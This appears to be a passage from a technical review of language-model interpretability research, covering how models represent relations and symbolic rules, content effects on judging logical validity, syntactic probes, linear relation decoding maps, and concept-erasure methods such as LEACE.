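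The evidence comes only from prompts the researchers selected, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and could reach the same answer by different steps. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain how the model forms them. The researchers tested the swaps in the original model, and the results support the traced account, but only for the features and prompts tested.

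### Relations with a direction

"Opposite of" holds in both directions, so a model can use it without recording which word plays which role, but it has to track the roles for "depends on". In the earlier *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", which also have a direction. Some prompts used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday", and others showed a row of symbols and asked for the letter or word on one side of a star. Unlike opposites and categories, these relations had no stable vector across the different forms. The activations reflected familiar sequences such as the alphabet, or whether the prompt contained letters or words.

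The same study found that a concept vector in the model's activations could represent the right verbal relation even when the model answered with the wrong word.

Diera and Scherp tested direction with word pairs such as "dog" and "animal". They trained linear probes to distinguish hypernymy (the relation to a more general term) and hyponymy (the relation to a more specific one) from synonyms, opposites and unrelated pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for opposites, 84% for hyponymy, 75% for hypernymy and 74% for synonyms.

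Diera and Scherp then reversed the word order in the hypernymy and hyponymy pairs, which should swap their labels. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that started as hypernymy, and from 89% to 65% for pairs that started as hyponymy. Accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 91%. They conclude that models encode the hierarchy in a biased way, representing direction unevenly.

But 65% is also evidence that the activations encode direction. A probe that ignored word order would give each reversed pair the same label as before, so it could hardly be right on more than the 11% it originally got wrong. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, fell from 74% to 45% on hyponymy, which is still above the roughly 26% such a probe could reach.

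Changing the sentence template had a larger effect. The training sentences followed three templates, such as "The word A relates to B". With the new template "A occurs with B", the average accuracy across layers fell by 25 percentage points, although accuracy at the best layer held up. Diera and Scherp attribute the loss to the probe's calibration, not to missing information. They may be right, but a probe trained on one wording would still fail at many layers when tested on another.

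They also decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder and intervened on the 256 features that mattered most to the probe for each relation. Adding the hypernymy features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe labelled as hypernymy by 69 percentage points, and adding the hyponymy features raised the share labelled as hyponymy by 75 points. Removing the features from genuine pairs reduced the probe's margin much more for hyponymy than for hypernymy, which they take to mean that hypernymy is spread redundantly over many features. The labels differed less, since after removal the probe no longer recognised 41% of the hyponymy pairs and 35% of the hypernymy pairs. All of these effects are on the probe's output, not on the text the model generates.

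### Rules about arbitrary symbols

One way to stop a model from relying on vocabulary is to use unrelated words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B random tokens that followed the same two rules as Li and Webb's symbols: ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. For example, after "moss key moss" and "lamp fork lamp", "duck pin" should continue with "duck". The model was right 95% of the time after two examples.

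Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "moss", such a head finds the earlier "moss" and passes on its place in the example, not the word. The result amounts to "this is an A".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last token of each complete example, find an A there, and predict another A.
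3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, turn the variable back into a token. They look up which token is the A of the unfinished example and copy "duck".

The first stage resembles the Abstractor, which replaces the usual values with symbols that do not depend on the objects. Here ordinary training seems to have produced something similar in a model without that design.

The main evidence comes from patching between carefully matched prompts. "Moss key moss" and "key moss moss" end in the same token, but that token is an A in the first and a B in the second. If moving a head's output between such prompts changes the answer, the difference must lie in the variable, since the final token is the same. Patching had an effect in early layers at the ends of the examples, and in middle layers at the end of the whole prompt. A second comparison kept the rule and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished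 example. Patching then had an effect in late layers, as the account predicts for retrieval. The attention patterns also largely matched the proposed stages. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar when the variable was the same, while those of the retrieval heads were similar when the token was the same.

This account is more complete than the one function vectors provide, because it describes how the model could get from the examples to the answer. But it covers only sameness, a special relation that the model can detect by comparing two tokens directly. Comparing tokens would not show that a tapeworm depends on its host. The model must have learned that in training or get it from the text.

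Li and Webb (Webb is also an author of the earlier paper) later trained small transformers from scratch that solve the task, and found that they share only the first stage. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule by a rotation instead of using the other two kinds of head. At the end of the prompt, they held the unfinished example's A and B in two separate sets of directions, and later layers read the answer from one of them.

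In a simplified picture, the network stores two tokens as the pair (*a*, *b*) and reads its answer from the second place. Under ABB, it leaves the pair unchanged and outputs *b*, while under ABA it rotates the pair by 90 degrees to (−*b*, *a*) and outputs *a*. The three-stage account therefore describes only one way a network can follow such a rule. Even symbol abstraction heads are not essential, since networks without attention heads passed Li and Webb's test of swapping one pattern's average activation for the other's.

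They also found that a network can solve the task without variables at first and acquire them later. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, swapping the averages changed the answer only 5% of the time when the network first reached 95% accuracy. Much longer training raised this rate sharply, and training on ten rules instead of two raised it to 95%.

### When objects and relations compete

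Matching the relation and matching the related things can lead to the same answer, so a correct answer does not always show which one a model did. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, used a task from psychology that separates the two. They gave image-capable models two pictures that shared a nonsense name, and asked which of two other pictures should have the same name. For example, the first picture might show circles in the pattern small, large, small, and the second might show triangles in the same pattern. The models then chose between a picture that repeated the pattern with squares and one that reused the circles and triangles but broke the pattern. Adults tend to choose by relation, and young children by object.

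GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match every time when they had to answer directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 42.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 32%. When they were prompted to reason step by step in writing, Haiku's rate rose to almost 100% and GPT-5.4 mini's to 83%. Within families of openly available models, larger models generally chose the relational match more often. The strongest models were less reliable when the shared property was the number of objects, and GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5%.

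Minegishi and colleagues then compared the activations for the four pictures at each layer. In two mid-sized Qwen models, the samples were most similar to the candidate with the same objects in the early layers, and to the candidate with the same relation in the later layers. In the smallest Qwen model, whose choices were at chance, the samples were most similar to the candidate with the same objects at every layer. The target patterns used to score object and relation similarity have a correlation of −0.5, so a layer that scores high on one will tend to score low on the other.

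Next, they patched individual attention heads in Gemma 4 26B. One head near the end of the network strongly pushed the model towards the relational answer, and another, in the middle, pushed it towards the object answer. Setting the three strongest relational heads to zero reduced relational choices from 100% to 50%. They conclude that two circuits compete and that the stronger one determines the direct answer.

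The drop to 50% does not fit this very well. If an object circuit remained after the relational one was gone, the model should choose by object and score well below 50%. A score at chance suggests that the removed heads were passing on the final choice between "A" and "B". The patching could not rule this out, because the relational answer was a different letter in each of its two runs, so a head that only carried the chosen letter would also look relational.

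Some evidence suggests that the heads do more than that. Removing them also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the answer is a grid of colours, more than removing random heads did. But random heads are a weak comparison, because most heads have little effect on anything.

When Gemma could reason in writing, it chose the relational match in all 60 trials even with the three heads still set to zero, so it can do the task without them. In the written reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues inspected, models first described the pattern common to the samples and then looked for it in the candidates. After a model has written the pattern down, it can read it from its own text.

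## Does subject matter influence judgements that should depend on structure alone?

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on the form of the argument. For example, "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid whatever A, B and C stand for. Logic is therefore useful for testing whether subject matter interferes with judgement, because a researcher can change what an argument is about, keep its form, and know that the correct answer stays the same.

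An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In this research, an argument counts as plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. Neither property guarantees the other, as these examples from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, illustrate:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
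|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The valid examples assume that labradors and canines exist. A valid argument can reach a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, which is why the top-right example includes the false premise that all canines are cats.

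People often confuse an argument's validity with the believability of its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when they believed the conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found a similar bias in the language models of the time. Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The effect almost disappeared on an easier task, with questions such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas.

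Lampinen and colleagues also tried nonsense words, which should neither help nor mislead. GPT-3.5 and an older model, Chinchilla, tended to call every argument valid regardless of its form, so removing the content did not reveal an underlying logical ability in those two models.

### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a larger test from the 64 ways of combining two premises in classical logic, 27 of which allow a valid conclusion. They filled each with ten sets of words, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one. This gives 64 × 10 × 2 = 1,280 syllogisms. About 42% are valid in both the plausible and implausible halves, so the plausibility of a conclusion does not help predict whether it is valid.

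They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either directly or after reasoning in writing. If *A* is the accuracy on one kind of argument, the content effect is

½ [*A*(valid, plausible) − *A*(valid, implausible) + *A*(invalid, implausible) − *A*(invalid, plausible)]

A value of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it decides every answer. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the calculation is

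½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348

Written reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 with direct answers and from about zero to 0.147 with written reasoning. It shrank in every model except Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect with direct answers.

People's main error is to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. But in nine of the ten models, plausibility clearly affected judgements of valid arguments more than judgements of invalid ones, so their more typical error was to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was false. Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 29% of valid arguments with false conclusions as valid.

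*DERELAB* (2026) reports a related bias when models must revise a conclusion after seeing new evidence. Prior beliefs significantly affected the answers in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's bias to nearly zero on one of the two types.

### Do validity and plausibility share a direction?

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of the effect in the activations. They averaged a model's activations just before its answer, separately for arguments it classified as valid and as invalid, and used the difference between the two averages as a validity vector. They made a plausibility vector in the same way from a separate task, in which the model classified single statements as true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector reversed nearly all of the model's answers on the corresponding task.

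In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, though one passage of the paper puts the lower end at 0.48. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues also made vectors for judging whether a request is harmless and which of two terms is more general. These were much less similar to the validity vector, at 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

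Part of this similarity could come from sorting the arguments by the model's own answers, since a biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. The published accuracies imply that when Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, about two thirds of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with little more than a third of those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages would therefore include some plausibility even if the network represented validity separately. But this can't be the whole explanation. With written reasoning, both shares are close to half, yet across all the models the vectors were about as similar as with direct answers.

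That finding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the overlap causes the content effect, since written reasoning removed most of the effect but left the overlap in place. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain this. However, within each prompting style, models with more similar vectors tended to have larger content effects. In their regression, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a content effect about 0.06 larger, while answering directly instead of reasoning was associated with one 0.19 larger.

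As a causal test, they used each vector to steer the other judgement. The plausibility vector could reverse judgements of validity, and the validity vector could reverse judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where steering reversed more than 75% of answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the figure was about 50%.

These results show that the two judgements share some mechanism, but it may not be specific to logic or knowledge. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and the vectors work best in late layers, where a model prepares its answer. A direction representing general approval of a statement would produce the same similarity and transfer. The two controls don't rule this out, because neither involves judging whether something is correct. A better control would be an unrelated question with a "correct" or "incorrect" answer, such as whether a word is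 spelled properly.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result at one layer while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they were more evenly spread over plausible and implausible conclusions.

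In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure may be a copying error, because the main table gives the same figure for written reasoning. All these figures are best cases, because the researchers picked the layer with the best combination of accuracy and content effect. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between plausible and implausible arguments at that layer unchanged, so it doesn't remove plausibility from the representation there. The correction must come from how later layers process the shifted activations.

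### Extra heads for real words

An earlier study, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), found signs of interference between attention heads. It traced how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some heads first push the model to repeat B, as in the first premise. Another head then suppresses B because it has already occurred twice, and later heads bring C to the end of the text. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside this circuit with averages, performance on letters recovered completely.

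Removing the circuit also hurt performance on real words, so the model does reuse it. But the circuit by itself could restore the original performance only when the premises were true, not when they were false, as in "All people are blond".

Kim and colleagues then changed the first term, which should have no effect on the choice between B and C. The model's average preference for C stayed the same when the terms were letters but fell by 0.66 on a logarithmic scale when they were real words, though the size of the change varied widely. They conclude that other heads add world knowledge to a mechanism that would otherwise work on any terms. In this small model, at least, the mechanism is rather shallow, because it suppresses a repeated word instead of applying a rule of logic.

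A system can avoid the problem if the part that judges validity never receives the words. SemEval, a series of competitions in language technology, included a task in 2026 on separating content from formal reasoning. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used simple text rules and a language model to extract the logical form of each argument, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and got a perfect score on the basic English task. Like CoRelNet, their system passes only the structure to the part that makes the judgement, so its score is weak evidence about whether a language model can judge validity without interference from subject matter.

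Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model make the judgement itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments in which placeholders stood for real things, and reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15 percentage points. The competition defines this effect somewhat differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. Even an effect this small greatly lowers the competition score, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)). The score in this case is 44.86.

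### When grammar stands in for the subject

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat form as a sign of subject matter. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. The form they studied was grammatical, the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in a sentence, rather than the relational structure expressed by "depends on".

They took facts from Wikipedia in four subject areas (places, people, organisations and creative works) and gave each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, so a sentence about a place and its country might say that one "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 such examples, then asked the models for the same facts using either the usual pattern or one from another subject area. They also tested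 the usual pattern with some words replaced by antonyms. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models.

| Model size | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Usual pattern with antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Accuracy drops sharply when the pattern is unfamiliar, but this isn't clearly a failure of understanding. A sentence that only mentions an "association" doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a composer. Apart from the name in the sentence, the grammatical pattern was the best clue in the training data, so relying on it was reasonable. The antonym column is more worrying, because the models gave the same answers even when the new wording changed the meaning. Still, the grammatical pattern alone wasn't enough, since accuracy fell to between 0.13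 and 0.24 when random words filled it.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using templates from a public set of training instructions. When classifying the sentiment of tweets with words replaced by synonyms, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.69 with templates from the familiar group and 0.36 with the others. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 0.33.

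These drops are hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues couldn't observe which templates were familiar to a model, so they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model would probably also do worse with synonyms on templates it had already failed, whatever the cause of the failure. They also call their results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they don't know whether these models trained on the instructions. They didn't test reasoning models. They also report that such associations can make a model less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

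### Reading grammar from nonsense

Probes for grammar can also depend on meaning. A syntactic probe uses a model's activations to predict which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two such probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences with many of the real words replaced by made-up ones. For example, "The parasite drains its host" might become "The blick snarps its trome". The grammar is the same, so a probe that detected only grammar should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

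Both probes did worse on all three models (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa). The share of links that one probe identified fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, although with BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline without information about context. For the other probe, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by 53%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack grammar, because the problem may be in the probes. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning helps to predict the links. The researchers would have preferred to train them on nonsense too, but didn't have enough made-up words. Made-up words are also unusual input for the models, so some of the drop in performance may not come from the probes.

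Later work has found other weaknesses in syntactic probes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes too often link words that are close together and make more errors when there are additional nouns. They still identified grammatical links far more accurately than the baseline, and a word's predictability had no apparent effect. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the accuracy of syntactic probes did not generally predict a model's performance on grammar tests.

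*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the language model itself rather than a probe. It compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on text whose content words have been randomly replaced with other words. A smaller drop in predictive performance suggests that a model relies more on structure.

### When content is good evidence

One could reply that a system should use content because structure and content are correlated in real text. Suppose all the arguments a reader meets have true premises, half of them are valid, and 60% of the invalid ones have true conclusions. A true conclusion then raises the probability that an argument is valid from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%, while a false conclusion lowers it to zero.

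Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models learn something like this from their training data, since most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest that content effects may arise because they help a model predict text that is mostly believable. They also mention the possibility that models copy the reasoning errors of the people who wrote the text.

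However, a false conclusion shows that an argument is invalid only if its premises are true. In "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats", the first premise is false. That already explains the false conclusion, so the conclusion doesn't count against the argument's validity. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B still rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Even if judging arguments by their conclusions is a useful habit, rejecting these arguments is a mistake in applying it.

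How much weight content deserves also depends on how reliably the system reads the structure. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 19 to 1 that a parasite depends on its host rather than the reverse, then reads a sentence as stating the reverse. If the reader confuses the order one time in ten, the odds that the sentence does state the reverse are only 9 to 19, or about 32%, so it makes sense to suspect a misreading. If the reader confuses the order one time in a thousand, those odds rise to 999 to 19, or about 98%. A sensible prior should therefore matter less as reading improves. This fits the findings that content effects are small on easy comparisons and shrink when models reason in writing, though it doesn't prove that models weigh evidence this way.

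Whether using content is an error also depends on the question. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, may use any clue that helps on real text. But someone who claims that a model represents grammar has to exclude clues that come from meaning. Likewise, knowledge of biology helps decide whether a parasite depends on its host in nature, but it shouldn't override a clear statement in a text when the question is what that text claims. A detector that assumes subsidiaries depend on their parents will be right about most companies, but it will tend to fail an auditor looking for parents that depend on a single subsidiary.

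## Can linear algebra divide a network into structure and content?

If subject matter interferes with judgements about structure, an obvious remedy is to separate the two and keep only the part that's needed. With linear algebra, a researcher can try to find one matrix per relation that works on every subject, project the content out of the activations, or split an attention head's scores into a part that depends on order and a part that doesn't.

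### One map per relation

Many facts consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "the tapeworm depends on the pig". Suppose a network gets from the subject's vector to the object's vector by

object ≈ *W* × subject + *b*

where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject. The relation would then be in *W* and *b*, and the subject matter in the vectors they act on.

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such maps in GPT-J and two other models. They took the subject's vector from an intermediate layer and the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. For eight example facts, they calculated how much each number in the second vector changes when a number in the first changes slightly. They averaged the eight resulting tables of derivatives to get *W*. To get *b*,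 they multiplied each table by its subject vector, subtracted the result from the second vector, and averaged the differences. Because *W* understated the subject's influence, they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

They tested 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, using only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the map chose the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. Adding only a constant vector, without *W*, did worse. The maps also worked in reverse. To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, one multiplies the difference between the two object vectors by an approximate inverse of *W* and adds the result to the vector for Miles Davis.

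Other relations had no such map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

### What the maps extract

Even a map that matches the model may not represent the relation it came from. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) examined all 47 relations together in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. In GPT-J, each *W* has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the full set has about 788 million. They replaced the set with a tensor network, in which each relation's map is a weighted sum of a few shared maps, each limited to a small number of dimensions. With eight shared maps and 100 dimensions on each side, the network needs about 932,000 numbers.

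Tensor networks with under a million numbers gave more right answers than the original maps, which averaged 41%. But the comparison is uneven, because Christ and colleagues trained the tensor networks on the right answers, while each original map came from eight examples. On facts left out of training, the compressed maps matched or beat a simple baseline, always giving the relation's most common answer, in only 34 of the 47 relations.

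Their other experiment gives more evidence about structure. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and counted the correct answers. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with around 65% of answers correct. Maps for relations involving countries also worked on one another's subjects. Some overlaps were less meaningful. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "tallest" and "tall" begin with the same token. Another group of maps mostly copied their input, which is enough to get from a theorem to the mathematician in its name.

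Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than encoding distinct relations. A map fitted to parasites and their hosts might extract "the animal associated with this one". It would then return a prey animal's predator as readily as a parasite's host, even though the prey does not depend on the predator.

The maps for opposites are a partial exception. The adjective and noun maps worked on each other's words, and the two sets have different answers, so a shared list of likely answers can't explain the transfer. However, a tensor network trained on some of the relations produced a working map for a new one only when the new relation was close enough to a familiar one for their maps to be interchangeable. Results were much better for arithmetic operations such as "plus 6", where maps for held-out operations were right 96% of the time.

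### Predicting which relations have a map

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that whether a linear map works depends mainly on the subject's vector. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father agreed 7.5% of the time. This may be because a country's vector already contains its capital in a prominent form, whereas few people are known for who their father is.

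To test this, they built an "entity lens" that uses no information about the relation. It estimates what the model would say after a neutral prompt such as "Russia is known for":

lens output = average over *i* of *J*ᵢ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the subject's vector, the *x*ᵢ are the vectors of other subjects of the same type, and *J*ᵢ is the table of derivatives at *x*ᵢ. They then recorded how highly this output ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear maps, compared with 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. In three of those six, reading the subject's vector directly through the model's output layer predicted the accuracy at least as well.

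The gender map is an exception. It does well even though a name is not known for its gender, because there are only a couple of possible answers. The map for universities is another exception, but its score is inflated because the scoring checks only the first token, and the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Within a single relation, the lens was much worse at predicting which individual facts the map would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24.

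Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of the map carries the relation. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so the two questions have different answers. The complete map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 countries. When they kept its *b* but took *W* × subject from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The opposite exchange reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. *b* alone gave no correct answers. Exchanging parts between the maps for an athlete's sport and playing position had similarly small effects.

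In these cases the relation seems to be mostly in *b*, the added term, while *W* × subject supplies facts about the country or the athlete. The related pairs make this easier, since capitals and largest cities are both cities. These cases are the closest the maps come to cleanly separating structure from content, but the separation seems to work only if the subject's vector already contains the answer.

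### Two ways to remove the same content

Instead of looking for the relation, one can remove everything else. Let the structure direction be *s* = (1, 0) and the content direction *c* = (0.5, 0.866), both of length one and 60 degrees apart. An activation is

*m* × *s* + *n* × *c* = (*m* + 0.5*n*, 0.866*n*)

where *m* is 1 for forward sentences and −1 for reverse ones, and *n* is 1 for biology and −1 for business.

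The usual way to delete *c*, subtracting each activation's component along it, is an orthogonal projection. Applied to *s*, it gives

(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, −0.433)

which has length 0.866. Some of *s* has gone because *s* points partly along *c*. An oblique projection instead moves each activation parallel to *c* until it reaches the line through *s*:

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* − 0.577*y*, 0)

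This sends *c* to zero and leaves *s* unchanged. Both projections remove *c* completely, as does projecting along *c* onto any other line that isn't parallel to it. Deciding to remove *c* therefore doesn't determine what to keep.

The two results contain the same information, since one is *m* × (0.75, −0.433) and the other is *m* × (1, 0). A newly trained probe would do equally well on either. But the difference affects the rest of the network because its weights are fixed. A later unit that reads the first coordinate would receive *m* after the oblique projection but only 0.75*m* after the orthogonal one.

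It is also easy to delete the wrong direction. The best probe for content reads the second coordinate, because *s* does not affect it. But deleting the probe's direction, (0, 1), leaves *m* + 0.5*n* in the first coordinate, which the topic still affects. A second probe would find the topic there, and deleting that probe's direction too would leave nothing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the underlying confusion between a probe, which measures an activation, and a steering vector, which moves it. Both are stored as lists of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change, and converting one into the other requires an inner product.

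Repeated probing shows the same problem in practice. In BERT, 20 rounds of fitting probes for parts of speech and deleting the dimensions they used removed 360 dimensions. A classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The closed-form method in *LEACE* (2023) removed all the linearly readable information by deleting 17 dimensions.

### Choosing what to keep

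LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem that linear predictors can't do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. (This holds for any convex loss, a family that includes the losses normally used to train linear classifiers.) An eraser must therefore send the difference between the class averages, δ, to zero. Among the projections that do so, LEACE picks the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For two classes it is

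erased *x* = *x* − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Another way to obtain the same result is to rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, project orthogonally, and undo the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary deletion is the special case in which the average is zero and no rescaling is necessary.

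When there are equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence, δ points along *c*, and LEACE gives the oblique projection that leaves *s* unchanged. This projection is best whichever inner product measures the change, but it depends on the data through Σ.

An eraser's effect on a model can depend heavily on what the eraser keeps. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B with its own method raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from the frequency of each token (2.90). Given the same activations, SAL removes the same directions, but it uses an orthogonal projection and does not correct for the average activation. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

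SPLINCE uses a different criterion by preserving the covariance between the activations and a label that matters for the task. In the running example, that label would be the direction of dependence. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares SPLINCE with LEACE.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product. A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse transpose leaves all the predictions unchanged. So at this layer, one could widen the angle between *s* and *c* from 60 to 90 degrees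 without changing the model's predictions.

Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, in which two concepts are perpendicular if one can vary either without changing the other, as with a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. In practice, one can calculate it from the covariance Σ of the word vectors, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does:

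⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*

If *m* and *n* vary independently across the vocabulary, this makes the inner product of (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) equal to

*xx*′ − 0.577(*xy*′ + *yx*′) + 1.667*yy*′

For *s* and *c*, this equals 0.5 − 0.577 × 0.866 = 0. Removing *c* orthogonally in this geometry is the same as the oblique projection in the original geometry.

We can use the definition to choose a projection only if we already know that structure and content can vary separately. Finding that two directions are orthogonal is weak evidence of this. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum critique, reports that orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. The method also estimates a concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words. That suits pairs like "king" and "queen", but not reversing who depends on whom, because that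 change doesn't correspond to replacing one word with another.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE can leave a topic easy to recognise. Suppose there are equal numbers of biology and business sentences, and 90% of the biology sentences are forward while 90% of the business sentences are reverse. Because topic and structure are correlated, the difference between the topic averages points along *c* + 0.8*s*. LEACE removes that direction and leaves (*m* − 0.8*n*) × *s*.

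| Sentence | Share of all sentences | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| forward, biology | 45% | 0.2 |
| reverse, biology | 5% | −1.8 |
| forward, business | 5% | 1.8 |
| reverse, business | 45% | −0.2 |

Both topics have an average of zero, so logistic regression learns nothing about the topic. Yet labeling every positive value as biology is right 90% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the averages are equal. SPLINCE would not help here, because it removes the same direction and so also keeps only a multiple of *m* − 0.8*n*.

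Among forward sentences alone, a cut-off at 1 separates the topics perfectly. Something similar happened when LEACE erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Before erasure, a classifier that predicted people's professions had a gap of 0.198 between men and women in how often it recognised a profession correctly. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the erased representations. Erasure had made the average representation the same for men and women across all professions, but not necessarily within each profession.

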